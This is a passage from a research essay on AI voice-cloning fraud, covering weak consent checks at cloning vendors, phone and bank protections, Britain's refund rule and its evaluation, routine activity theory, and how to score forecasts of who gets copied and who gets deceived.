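Gallup's definition of a scam excludes identity theft unless the scammer personally deceived the victim, so it misses people whose faces an offender copied to pass a bank's identity checks. Banks, telephone companies and Meta were among the funders. Some of them could face demands to refund victims, although it isn't obvious which way that would bias the results.

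### Data that could separate the forecasts

None of these records contradicts any of the three forecasts outright, but they don't support all parts of them equally.

| Record | What it supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 167 published cases | Spread of AI fraud from firms to individuals | Whether the frauds or the publicity changed |
| Resemble AI's list | Ordinary people harmed, often through copies of the famous | How many people each incident deceived |
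| FBI complaints mentioning AI | Large losses among investors and older savers | A trend, or frauds whose victims never suspected AI |
| FBI complaints from people over 60, by type | Little sign of extra growth in fake relatives | Grandparent calls apart from romance scams |
| British police reports | More reports and larger average losses | How much of the rise is awareness |
| Gallup's survey | Victims of all ages, more of them poor | Whether AI changed this pattern |

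The most serious gap in the data is who was copied. Complaint forms could close much of it by asking who the caller claimed to be, whether the victim had heard that person's voice before, and how often the two normally spoke. Victims can answer such questions. Zhang and colleagues learned from only seven interviews how familiar each copied person was to the victim, which no large dataset records. The answers would separate cloned relatives from cloned celebrities and invented strangers, even if nobody could prove that the voice was synthetic.

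Banks are a better place to collect scam reports than federal agencies. In the Gallup survey, 55% of scams were reported to a bank or other financial institution, about four times the share reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Banks also already know the customer's age, the amount and the payment method. If they pooled their records, researchers could see whether impersonation of relatives accounts for a growing share of fraud, and whether its victims are getting younger or poorer.

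A yearly survey could measure the same thing without relying on complaints, but it would have to be large. Reliably detecting a rise from 3% to 5% in the share of scams that involve someone posing as a relative would take about 1,500 scams, and therefore about 15,000 interviews, in each year. That is three times Gallup's sample. Asking about calls received would take fewer interviews than asking about money lost, because far more people get such calls than pay. If 5% of adults got a call from a supposed relative in the past year, 8,000 interviews would find about 400 of them. If 60% of those 400 had relatives who post speech online, compared with 50% of 400 similar people who got no such call, the survey would probably detect the difference.

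If the calls went mostly to families whose voices are public, that would support harm diffusion. If they went mostly to wealthier families, that would support the money forecast. The third view would gain support if neither factor mattered much.

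## Whether protection reaches likely victims as fast as cloning does

Once offenders can copy almost anybody, the outcome of a call may depend on the last element of routine activity theory, the capable guardian, which can be a person, a rule or a device. Two grandparents with the same savings and the same number of grandchildren on TikTok will fare differently if only one of them has a bank that holds suspicious payments. There are several possible guardians between the scammer and the money, starting with the company whose software makes the copy.

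### Consent checks

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six free or cheap voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from public recordings. They easily succeeded with four of the products, according to *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), the organisation's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to state that they had the right to clone the voice, for instance by ticking a box. Descript and Resemble AI made users speak a particular phrase first, which is an obstacle for an impersonator who has only a student's birthday video.

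Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), a July complaint to the FTC and state attorneys general, alleges that Speechify has since added a script for users to read aloud but doesn't check that they read it, and lets them upload an audio file instead. The testers got Speechify's voices to play a frightened grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail and begs Grandma not to tell Mom and Dad. The cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, billed annually.

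Other companies are stricter. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a video platform that requires verified consent from the person copied. The Turkish company behind Alania-2 makes customers who want a fine-tuned clone read a text live, and compares the voices. But Saygili and colleagues admit that for instant clones, the kind an impostor would want, the only safeguard is the user's statement of consent.

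Consumer Reports also wants companies to block clones of celebrities and politicians. That would not protect the student, because a company can keep a list of famous voices but not of everyone's. As cloning reaches people who aren't famous, companies can protect them only by checking consent.

A company's consent check works only if the offender has to use the company's service. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) notes that people can now run open models of the best available quality on their own computers. Anyone who downloads a model such as Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice without an account, a consent tick box or a record of what they made. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another downloadable model, urges others to add consent checks and watermarks before building products with it, but an impostor has no reason to do so.

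Some voice-cloning models add a watermark, an inaudible mark in the sound, to the speech they generate. *BanglaBox* (2026) adapts one of these models, so its Bangla speech carries the watermark too. But anyone running open code can usually remove the watermarking step, and a watermark protects a grandparent only if something on the phone line checks for it.

Consent checks still have some value. Brookman says that most scammers use commercial tools rather than building their own, and some would give up if they had to install a model themselves. But the rest need only one careless company or one free download, so strict checks at five of six companies would mostly send offenders to the sixth.

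### Caller authentication and warnings on phones

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make spoofing harder. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature to the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks it. The Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2026), explains that the signatures help investigators trace calls and help phone companies decide which to block or label. TransNexus, a company that sells call authentication, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) that a record 54.3% of calls arrived signed that month, which still left nearly half unsigned.

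A signature verifies the caller's number but not the caller's identity. Callers can rent numbers, so even calls with the highest rating aren't always safe, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) told the FCC. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules on which companies' calls a provider may carry. Even perfect signatures would not expose a scammer who poses as a grandson, calls from his own rented number and says that the police took his phone, as Schildhorn's caller did.

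Google's Scam Detection analyses what the caller says and warns the user during the call if it matches patterns common in fraud. It doesn't depend on spotting a synthetic voice, so better clones shouldn't weaken it. But it reaches few people. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* lists it as available for calls on Pixel phones in twelve countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States. Users have to switch it on, and it never runs on calls with their contacts, so a call that spoofs a grandchild's saved number could go unchecked.

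In June 2026 Google introduced a feature that flags a suspected fake call from a contact, but only if both people use Google's phone app. Abdullahi reports in *Google Rolls Out Android Fake Call Detection to Fight AI Voice Scams* that other manufacturers can adopt it.

A third tool shows a warning and imposes a 30-second wait when somebody opens a banking app while sharing their screen with a caller. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* credits a British trial with helping thousands of people end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. That number is encouraging, but some of those people would have hung up anyway, so a comparison with similar users who saw no warning would be much better evidence.

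### Call-backs and second approvals in firms

A call-back rule requires an employee who gets a payment request to end the call and ring the requester on a number the firm already has. A second-approval rule requires another employee to release the payment. Neither rule depends on anyone hearing that a voice is fake. The New York investment bank in the 2024 attempt lost nothing because its back office stopped a payment of about $2.85 million that an employee had already authorised.

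The value of a second approval depends on whether the second person judges independently. If a caller can convince an employee 10% of the time, two independent employees would both believe the story only 1% of the time. If the second trusts the first, the rate stays at 10%. The fake lawyer's script in the New York indictment included a non-disclosure agreement meant to keep the second person out altogether. Rules also constrain the people at the top least. The chairman of Fideuram told his finance department to send the money, and it did.

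There seem to be no published trials of call-back rules, and surveys measure something slightly different. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) and the software company SAS surveyed 713 anti-fraud professionals around the world for a 2026 report. According to *Study*, SAS's announcement of the results, only 7% said their organisations were more than moderately prepared to detect or prevent fraud that uses AI, and 77% had seen deepfake impersonation increase over two years. A quarter of organisations used machine learning against fraud, up from 18% in 2024, and 84% called budgets a major or moderate obstacle.

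SAS sells anti-fraud software, and respondents who want larger budgets have some reason to sound worried. The 7% is also little help in judging how many firms use call-backs. A firm that can't recognise a cloned voice may still be safe if its clerks ring the chief executive back before paying. But the survey reached organisations that have somebody working on fraud. A ten-person business usually has nobody doing that, so the smallest firms are probably less prepared than these figures suggest.

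### Families

Families can agree on a code word that a relative has to give in an emergency. This works against clones of any quality, because copying a voice doesn't reveal the word. Nobody appears to have measured how many families have a code word, or how often people remember to ask for it when the caller sounds like a distressed grandchild. A caller can also claim to be too upset to remember the word, and a real grandchild might say the same. Calling the relative back on their usual number needs no preparation, but it fails if they don't pick up.

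Stories that Consumer Reports collected from its members, which Brookman quotes, show families improvising these checks:

- A caller named Mac said he had broken his nose in New Jersey. The voice sounded exactly right, but the real Mac calls his grandmother "Gramma Beth", and this one had said "Gramma".
- A parent in Minnesota heard a daughter crying hysterically, then opened a location-sharing app and saw that she was at home.
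- A grandfather was getting ready to send money until he reasoned that if his grandchild were really in trouble, he would have heard from the mother.
- A grandparent in New York went to the bank for $5,000. The teller said it was a scam, and the grandparent didn't believe her, being sure of the grandson's voice.

These people volunteered their stories, nobody established that any of the voices were clones, and the broken nose is an old excuse. The teller's case still suggests that a more convincing voice may weaken a guardian who has to persuade the customer, but would not affect one who can hold the payment.

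### Bank checks and refunds

Banks make the last check before the money leaves. Confirmation of Payee, a British service, compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It catches a payment meant for a grandson that would go to a stranger, but not one where the caller has explained that the account belongs to a bail bondsman. A delay is harder for the caller to get around because it gives the real grandson time to ring. Since late October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment they reasonably suspect is fraudulent by up to 72 extra hours.

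The best evidence on any of these protections comes from a British rule that makes banks refund victims rather than block payments. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund most customers tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Before the rule, receiving banks had little financial reason to look for the accounts where fraudsters collect money.

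The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, commissioned an assessment of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these "authorised push payment" (APP) scams was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023, after allowing for a yearly summer peak. The table shows other changes.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
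|---|---|---|
| Scam payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on transfers abroad, which the rule doesn't cover | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, also not covered | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier's main argument that the rule caused the fall is that the banks with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut the rate by between 52% and 94%, while the best five cut it by at most 23%. Banks with an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway, but probably not by that much. In interviews, banks also said that the prospect of paying refunds led them to add holds, warnings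 and monitoring, or to add them sooner. One bank reported losses about 50% below its own forecast, but it had introduced several such measures together, so it's impossible to tell which of them worked.

UK Finance, the trade association for the banks that pay for the refunds, is less convinced. It says that refunds aren't stopping fraud and that, on its figures, this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Most of the disagreement is about dates, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim paid. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of the 2025 claims concern payments made before the rule took effect. For the same reason, Frontier can't yet say whether investment scams fell.

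Few people seem to have become careless because they expected a refund. Only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025. By March 2026 victims had got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to PSR (2026), and banks had rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care.

None of these figures separates cloned-voice scams from fake-shop scams. But a bank can hold a payment without knowing how the caller sounded, so the result should apply to cloned calls better than most results would.

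### Where offenders go next

The last two rows of the table may reflect displacement, in which offenders move to other targets or methods when the old ones are protected. Losses on transfers abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled. If the whole £39 million increase came from fraudsters avoiding the new rule, it would offset a little over half of the £73 million gain. The cryptocurrency figure is weaker evidence of displacement, because those scams had been growing since the spring of 2023, well before the rule.

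Protection can also help people who don't have it. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd called this a diffusion of benefits in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). In one of their examples, a British university put cameras over its car parks, and thefts also fell in one that the cameras didn't cover. They suggested that offenders may be deterred because they don't know where the protection ends, or discouraged because the crime is no longer worth the effort.

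For scam calls, a lot depends on whether the caller can see who is protected. Take the earlier invented figures, on which an average cloned call brings in $3.00. Suppose that a share $g$ of families have a protection that always works, such as a code word they never forget, and that callers can't tell which families these are. The average call then brings in $3.00 × (1 − $g$), and calling stops paying for everybody once

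$$g > 1 - \frac{c}{3.00}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a call in dollars.

| Cost of a call | Share of families that must be protected before calls stop paying |
|---|---|
| $2.50 | 17% |
| $1.00 | 67% |
| $0.10 | 97% |

If each call costs the scammer $2.50, one careful family in six would be enough to protect the other five. At ten cents a call, nearly every family needs its own protection. Automation therefore reduces the benefit that careful families provide to others, even if cloned voices get no better. If callers can tell who is protected, unprotected families get no benefit at any price and may get calls that would otherwise have gone to others. For example, callers can infer from a landline number that there is no smartphone to show a warning.

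Some British banks thought their new controls had helped against other kinds of fraud, while others said the work had taken staff and money away from fighting those other kinds. Among the five banks that had sent the least fraud relative to their size, results ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. The rises could be due to fraudsters moving to banks that had attracted little attention, or just to the swings expected in small numbers.

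Controls in large firms may push offenders towards small firms and households. John Gill, the ACFE's president, says that organisations that don't strengthen their defences as others do "will become bigger targets". That is a reasonable prediction, but the survey didn't test it. Such a shift would explain the smaller firms in the New York indictment, but so would cheaper attempts, even if large firms had done nothing to protect themselves. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare fraud against small firms before and after their larger competitors adopted call-back rules.

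The move to households is less likely to be displacement in the strict sense, because most of the extra calls would probably come from other offenders. A gang that has scripts for accounting departments and people to launder million-dollar transfers can more easily try a smaller company, or its original target's suppliers, than learn to collect cash from pensioners.

### People without guardians

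Protection most clearly misses people who live alone. DeStefano had bystanders who rang for help while the man was still threatening her. A caller who pleads for secrecy is trying to keep such people from finding out, and someone who lives alone and seldom talks to relatives already has few people around to notice. Phone warnings could stand in for a bystander, but they work only on recent phones of the right make, and somebody has to switch them on.

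Protection also lags behind cloning in some languages. Cloning reached Bangla as it reached English, through a downloadable model and some extra training. *BanglaBox* came out in October 2026, and Bangladesh is not among the twelve countries where Google offers Scam Detection for calls. Nor are Bulgaria and Malaysia, though an open model now clones voices in both countries' languages. Google has extended its warnings about text messages to more than 20 countries and several languages, including Arabic and Portuguese, so the gap may narrow. But developers can add a language to a cloning model whether or not its speakers have a warning system.

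In small firms, one person often receives a payment request, approves it and pays it. British refunds for push payment fraud cover individuals and the smallest businesses and charities. A firm with 30 employees is too big to qualify, and may well have no finance department to question a request from the boss. Push payment losses reported on business accounts came to £76 million in 2025.

How people pay may matter most. The British rule covers bank transfers within the country, but not gift cards, cryptocurrency or cash handed to a courier. American law generally protects customers from transfers they didn't authorise, but not from transfers they were tricked into making. In the United States, pressure on payment companies tends to come through the courts. In July 2026, for example, 46 states settled with a payment platform over allegedly weak fraud protections, according to the law firm Wiley's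 *Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

One person can face several of these gaps at once. A widower with a landline who withdraws cash for a courier gets no warning on his phone, no hold on a transfer and no refund. The only person who can stop him may be the bank teller, who has to convince him that the voice on the phone wasn't his grandson's.

### What would show protection gaining on cloning

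Cloning models improve noticeably within months, but regulation moves more slowly. The British regulator settled its refund rule in December 2023, brought it into force ten months later and published the evaluation in July 2026, with a consultation on changes to follow in December. Protection can still keep up at that pace, because the rule didn't need updating each time cloned voices improved, whereas synthetic speech detectors would.

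Google could easily test phone warnings by switching Scam Detection on for a random selection of new phones and leaving the choice to users on the others. Gallup's figures imply that about 0.9% of American adults a year lose money to a scam that begins with a phone call. Detecting a fall to 0.7% would take about 31,000 people in each group, followed for a year, which would be a large survey but would involve only a tiny share of the phones Google sells.

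For banks, the main figure to track is losses per £1 million sent, counted by the date of the scam and across every route, including transfers abroad and cryptocurrency. If this rate kept falling while more callers used clones, protection would be improving faster than cloning was spreading. If only the domestic rate fell, fraudsters would be avoiding the protection by using other routes.

Losses among people without protection would give the earliest warning that fraud is shifting to them. If protection also benefits people who don't have it, losses should fall among people with landlines, in countries without call warnings and in firms of 30 employees. If losses fall for Pixel owners and rise for people with landlines, protection is affecting who gets robbed more than it is affecting how many people get robbed.

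## How well theory and past forecasts have predicted victims

The expectation that protection will push fraud towards people with landlines and firms with 30 employees comes from routine activity theory, which researchers have been testing on fraud victims for about twenty years, with mixed results.

### What surveys of fraud victims found

Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig (2010), in *Routine Online Activity and Internet Fraud Targeting*, analysed a survey of 922 Florida adults from 2004 and 2005. About 15% said someone had tried to defraud them as consumers in the past year, and 3% said this had happened online. Fraudsters approached younger and better-educated people more often online, but only because those people spent more time there and bought more. People who bought from websites had nearly four times the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) of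 being approached online. This estimate is rough because only about 28 respondents reported an online approach, and it covers who was approached, not who lost money.

Leukfeldt and Yar studied actual victims of six kinds of cybercrime, using a survey of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly mattered. Accessibility and people's own precautions mattered for only some crimes, while the value of the target and technical protection had almost no effect. The weak result for value casts some doubt on the forecast that cloned voices and faces will be aimed at the richest targets, although a survey of individuals can't show whether offenders prefer firms to households.

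The most detailed test on older people surveyed households known to have sent money to fraudsters. US postal inspectors intercept payments mailed to fraudsters and return the money, so they know which households have paid. For *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote to 4,081 of these households, with a two-dollar bill visible through the envelope's window. They analysed answers from 823 people aged 60 and over, whose average age was 78. Respondents reported an average of 7.6 frauds in the past year, from fake prizes and investments to strangers posing as relatives or lovers.

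| Element of the theory | Measure | Difference in number of frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to offenders | Risky routines, such as entering sweepstakes and answering unknown callers (per point on a four-point scale) | 44% more |
| | Buying both lottery tickets and scratch cards, compared with neither | 50% more |
| | Being active online (per point on a four-point scale) | 14% fewer |
| Suitability | Loneliness (per point on a three-point scale) | 46% more |
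| | Being unable to find $2,000 in an emergency | 30% more |
| | Willingness to take financial risks (per point on a five-point scale) | 14% more |
| | Being in one's seventies or older, compared with one's sixties | No clear difference |
| Guardians | Living with others | No clear difference |
| | Frequent contact with friends and family | No clear difference |
| | Asking trusted people about money | No clear difference |

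The weak results for guardians don't fit the argument that people who live alone are the least protected. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may hide the offers from their families, as scammers tell them to, or may hear about fraudulent schemes from people they trust. A mail scam can also run for months in private, whereas a distress call lasts an hour or so, and the mothers who helped DeStefano only had to be there with her. Everyone in the sample came from a household that had already paid a mail fraudster, so the survey shows who loses money repeatedly, not who loses it for the first time. About a third reported no fraud, because they had forgotten or were ashamed, or because somebody else in the house had paid.

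In a March 2025 survey of 1,203 Michigan adults that covered younger people and online fraud, 9% said they had sent money in the past six months to someone who defrauded them online. Gallup's figure was only 6% for all kinds of scams over a full year, so the paid online panel probably included unusually exposed people or some careless answers.

With the other measures held constant, each step up a five-point scale of weekly hours on dating platforms raised the odds of having lost money by 49%, so people at the top of the scale had about five times the odds of people who never used these platforms. The increase was 28% per step for social media and 18% for games consoles, but time spent shopping or banking online made no clear difference. Knowing one's social media contacts was the only one of six precautions linked to less fraud, and it cut the odds by 27% per step. The odds fell by about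 2% with each year of age. The effect of dating platforms was stronger among men and disappeared among women.

Victims also differ by type of crime. Huber, Pospisil and colleagues (2025), in *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization*, surveyed a representative sample of Austrians and found that victims of financial, data and personal cybercrime differed in age, background and how well they protected themselves. In another survey, of 17,811 Europeans, younger people were more at risk of online shopping fraud and older people of online banking fraud. Patterns among victims of fake shops are therefore a poor basis for predicting who will pay a scammer posing as their grandson.

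*Examining older adults' vulnerability to online health scams* (2025) divides fraud into two stages, exposure and actual victimisation. The theory does better on exposure, since habits that put people in contact with strangers predict fraud in all of these surveys. But the surveys measured the habits of potential victims, not what their relatives post. In a cloned call, part of the exposure comes from a relative's habits, such as a student's posts from a birthday party, so the surveys don't test the theory on the part of the crime that cloning changes most.

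### Whether the theory can be wrong

Critics call the theory a truism. Every completed fraud had an offender who wanted money, a victim worth approaching and nobody who stopped it, so no completed crime can contradict the theory. The surveys partly support this complaint. When housemates make no difference, a defender can reply that they weren't *capable* guardians. Felson and Clarke's criterion of value suggests that offenders prefer people with money, yet the older people who couldn't raise $2,000 reported more frauds. A defender can still call them suitable because people short of money are more open to promises of it. If rich and poor people both count as suitable, the theory doesn't help identify the next victim.

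The complaint that the theory is a truism is much weaker when researchers fix their measures in advance, because its specific predictions can then turn out to be wrong. DeLiema and colleagues publicly registered seven hypotheses. Their data supported those on loneliness, money worries and appetite for risk, and partly supported the one on risky routines. The hypothesis on age failed in this sample, as did the two about guardians, which concerned social contact and financial advice.

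Clarke proposed a different test, which is whether reducing opportunity lowers total crime or only moves it elsewhere. A lower total would suggest that opportunity causes crime rather than only deciding where and when it happens. The British refund rule comes close to such a test. It reduced losses on domestic transfers by more than losses on transfers abroad rose, so it lowered total losses unless it also caused much of the growth in cryptocurrency losses. But this is evidence about preventing fraud, and the theory could be good at that and still predict victims poorly.

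### When software chooses the target

Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, argues that AI undermines assumptions that routine activity theory has made since 1979. (Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up money or access.) The theory assumes a human offender, but software can now write the messages, hold the conversation and adapt to replies with little human input, so Dzuba asks whether AI itself should count as the motivated offender. The theory also assumes that offenders put effort into choosing a target. If software finds and approaches people in bulk, even small frauds are profitable and almost anyone becomes a suitable target. Dzuba concludes that the theory in its current form doesn't adequately cover such crimes.

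The paper reviews 27 publications, narrowed down from 183, and many of its figures come from security companies. It compares older attacks with AI-assisted ones but doesn't test a prediction about victims.

Counting software as an offender would change little in a forecast, because the theory takes motivated offenders as given. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* concludes from that assumption that research should concentrate on victims' routines. The couriers in the Vermont case and the men charged in New York allegedly wanted money and arranged to collect it. Software lets such people make more calls at lower cost, which the theory can treat as better access to targets. A program that stole money for its own purposes would be harder to fit into the theory, but the police and court records of impersonation fraud describe people collecting the proceeds.

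Dzuba's argument about targets is stronger, though offenders do still choose. DeLiema and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program wasted scammers' time by posing as various potential victims, and the scammers preferred talking to an invented older widow over younger characters. But when calls cost almost nothing, scammers can call everyone and do most of the choosing after somebody picks up, as the software drops people who sound doubtful. Who gets defrauded should then depend less on habits that expose people to fraudsters and more on whatever makes people give in. If Dzuba is right, loneliness and money worries should become better predictors of fraud over the next few years, and time spent online a worse one. The survey by DeLiema and colleagues measured all three, so repeating it every year would show whether this is happening among older people who have already lost money.

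This argument applies only to the person deceived. An offender who clones voices has to choose whose voice to use for each phone number, so the copied person's visibility would still matter even if software called every phone in the country.

### The life cycle of a new crime

Felson and Clarke also proposed that thefts of a new product follow its sales through four stages. In the innovation stage, the product is expensive and hard to use, and only a few enthusiasts own it. In the growth stage, it becomes easier to use and more people want it, so thefts rise. They stay high during mass marketing. At saturation, most people who want the product have it, the price has dropped, and stealing it is hardly worth the risk. Laptops and video recorders were among their examples. Ken Pease, a British criminologist, called the surge in thefts during the middle stages a "crime harvest". Manufacturers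 sell a product without much thought for crime, offenders take advantage, and manufacturers add protection only afterwards.

Cloning doesn't fit this pattern exactly, because the new product is the offender's tool and not the thing stolen. A cloning program becomes more attractive to offenders as its price falls, unlike a laptop, which becomes less worth stealing. Saturation would have to come from bank holds, call-back rules, or people no longer treating a voice as proof of identity. There is a slight sign of the last change in Müller and Choong's listening game, whose players had become more suspicious of real recordings since 2021.

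The software has reached the mass market, since anyone can download a good model and run it on a phone or laptop. Its criminal use seems to be in the growth stage. Published cases and British police reports of AI fraud have risen sharply, but only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, and the Vermont ring apparently operated without cloning anyone. There is no evidence yet that most callers posing as relatives use clones, as they would in a mass-use stage.

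Even if forecasters know that cloning is at an early stage of adoption, its growth so far can't show whether it will become a niche method or a standard one. Suppose that AI's share of FBI complaints follows an S-curve and rises from 2.2% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 (an invented figure). If the share eventually levels off at 10%, it will be 6.1% in 2027 and 9.5% in 2030. If it eventually reaches 100%, it will be 7.2% in 2027 and 33% in 2030. A small change in public awareness could produce the 2027 difference.

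### Scoring earlier forecasts

Several past forecasts are specific enough to compare with what happened. They include the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, a 2020 ranking of possible AI crimes by Caldwell and colleagues at University College London, and a 2024 projection of fraud losses by the consultancy Deloitte. The most recent is from Shufti, an identity-checking company, and appears in Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026).

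| Forecast | Who is copied | Who is deceived | Amount and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | People whose friends or colleagues are worth deceiving | People who weren't worth attacking before, but also carefully chosen wealthy ones | None |
| Caldwell and colleagues, 2020 | Children of elderly parents, public figures | Elderly parents, staff who control access, the public | None |
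| Deloitte, 2024 | Not specified | Not specified | $40 billion in US losses in 2027 |
| Shufti, 2026 | Mostly nobody | Identity checks | 495% more attempts in 2026 than in 2025 |

Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change. Individuals make up a growing share of published AI fraud cases, and software now imitates voices well enough that most listeners mistake a clone for the real speaker. But the group expected attackers to become both less selective and more precise, so its forecast would be supported by a rise in victims of modest means and also by the Hong Kong police's remark that criminals had become better at identifying high-value targets. Because the forecast also gave no dates or amounts, almost any outcome would have counted as a success.

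Caldwell and colleagues asked about thirty people from universities, government and business to compare possible crimes by harm, profit, ease and how hard they would be to stop. Audio and video impersonation ranked highest, which looks right six years later. One of their examples covered both the person copied and the people deceived: a criminal poses on a video call as the child of elderly parents to get their money. Such scams do happen, mostly by phone. But in FBI complaints that mention AI, investment fraud accounts for most of the losses and distress scams like these for a tiny part. The group also foresaw fake videos of public figures, but expected them to be used to manipulate public opinion rather than to sell investments.

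Deloitte projected that fraud using generative AI would grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Steady growth between those figures would put 2025 at about $22 billion. That is 25 times the $893 million in FBI complaints that mentioned AI, and more than three times the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion, which is meant to allow for unreported losses. The FBI's total for all internet crime was $12.5 billion in 2023, almost the same as Deloitte's starting figure, and $20.9 billion in 2025. Deloitte's projection has so far been a good forecast of reported internet crime in general, but it doesn't predict who loses the money.

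Shufti's figure covers attempts to fool identity checks, and its breakdown shows that little of the increase involves copying anyone. Security Management reports that forged documents made up 11.9% of deepfake fraud in 2025 and that Shufti expects them to increase 40-fold, which alone would produce about 94% of the whole rise. Shufti expects entirely invented faces, which made up 42.3%, to grow by 73%. That leaves almost no growth for live video deepfakes and face swaps, the two categories that include copying a real person's face, so the number of people whose faces are copied might hardly change even if attempts rise by 495%. The figure also isn't a forecast of victims, because Shufti's clients would have caught the attempts it covers.

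### Writing a forecast that somebody can check

*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for questions about AI harm that would have prevented most of these problems. Each question names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, in the form "Among [people at risk] who [are exposed], how many [suffer the harm] in [a period]?" Counting harm only among exposed people shows whether a scam is getting more effective or just more common.

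Analysts then estimate harm $H$ and exposure $E$ for two periods and compare the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per exposure, $H/E$. Mengesha and colleagues call a problem "escalating" if both are rising and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising. They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range for either $H$ or $E$ spans more than a factor of a hundred.

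In their example of deepfake investment scams, incidents in a public database implied between 23 and 970,166 victims in 2025. Their alternative estimate was 1.24 million, which they reached by multiplying FBI complaints by about twenty, because only 4.8% of fraud victims in surveys from 2005 to 2017 had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. They couldn't measure exposure well enough either, and classified the trend as unknown.

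A workable question for distress scams would be "Among Americans aged 60 and over who get a phone call from someone posing as a relative in trouble, how many send money in a calendar year?" The question doesn't mention AI, so nobody has to determine whether a voice was cloned. Roughly 80 million Americans are 60 or over, and the other figures below are invented.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
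| People who get such a call | 4.0 million (5%) | 6.4 million (8%) | +60% |
| People who send money | 80,000 | 96,000 | +20% |
| People who send money per 1,000 called | 20 | 15 | −25% |

The trend counts as mitigating because each call succeeds less often. But there are still 16,000 more victims, and Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating the label "mitigating" as a reason to do nothing.

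Their method allows for uncertainty in real estimates by replacing each one with a range of possible values, drawing from the ranges thousands of times and counting how often each label comes up. About 8,000 interviews a year would measure the number of people called to within a factor of 1.1. If bank records measured the number who pay only to within a factor of 1.5, the success rate would fall in 83% of the draws and rise in 17%. The method uses the gap of 66 percentage points as its confidence in the direction and labels the rest of the probability unclassifiable. The result is a 55% chance that the trend is mitigating, an 11% chance that it is escalating, and a 34% chance that the data are too uncertain to classify it.

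To test whether cloning matters, a forecasting question has to compare people called by someone impersonating a relative who has public recordings with people called by someone impersonating a relative who has none. A believer in harm diffusion could give a 60% probability that in 2027 the share who send money will be at least 50% higher in the first group. A sceptic might give 15%. A standard way to score them is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If it comes true, the believer scores 0.16 and the sceptic 0.72. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.02.

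Checking that forecast would take a very large survey. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% in the share of recipients who pay takes about 3,800 recipients in each group, which means interviewing about 150,000 people if 5% get such a call. Asking whether recipients believed the caller would take far fewer interviews because more people believe than pay. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% would take about 290 recipients in each group, or some 12,000 interviews if the groups are equal in size. That survey would show whether public recordings make the calls more convincing, but researchers would still need bank records to find out whether the recordings increase victims' losses.
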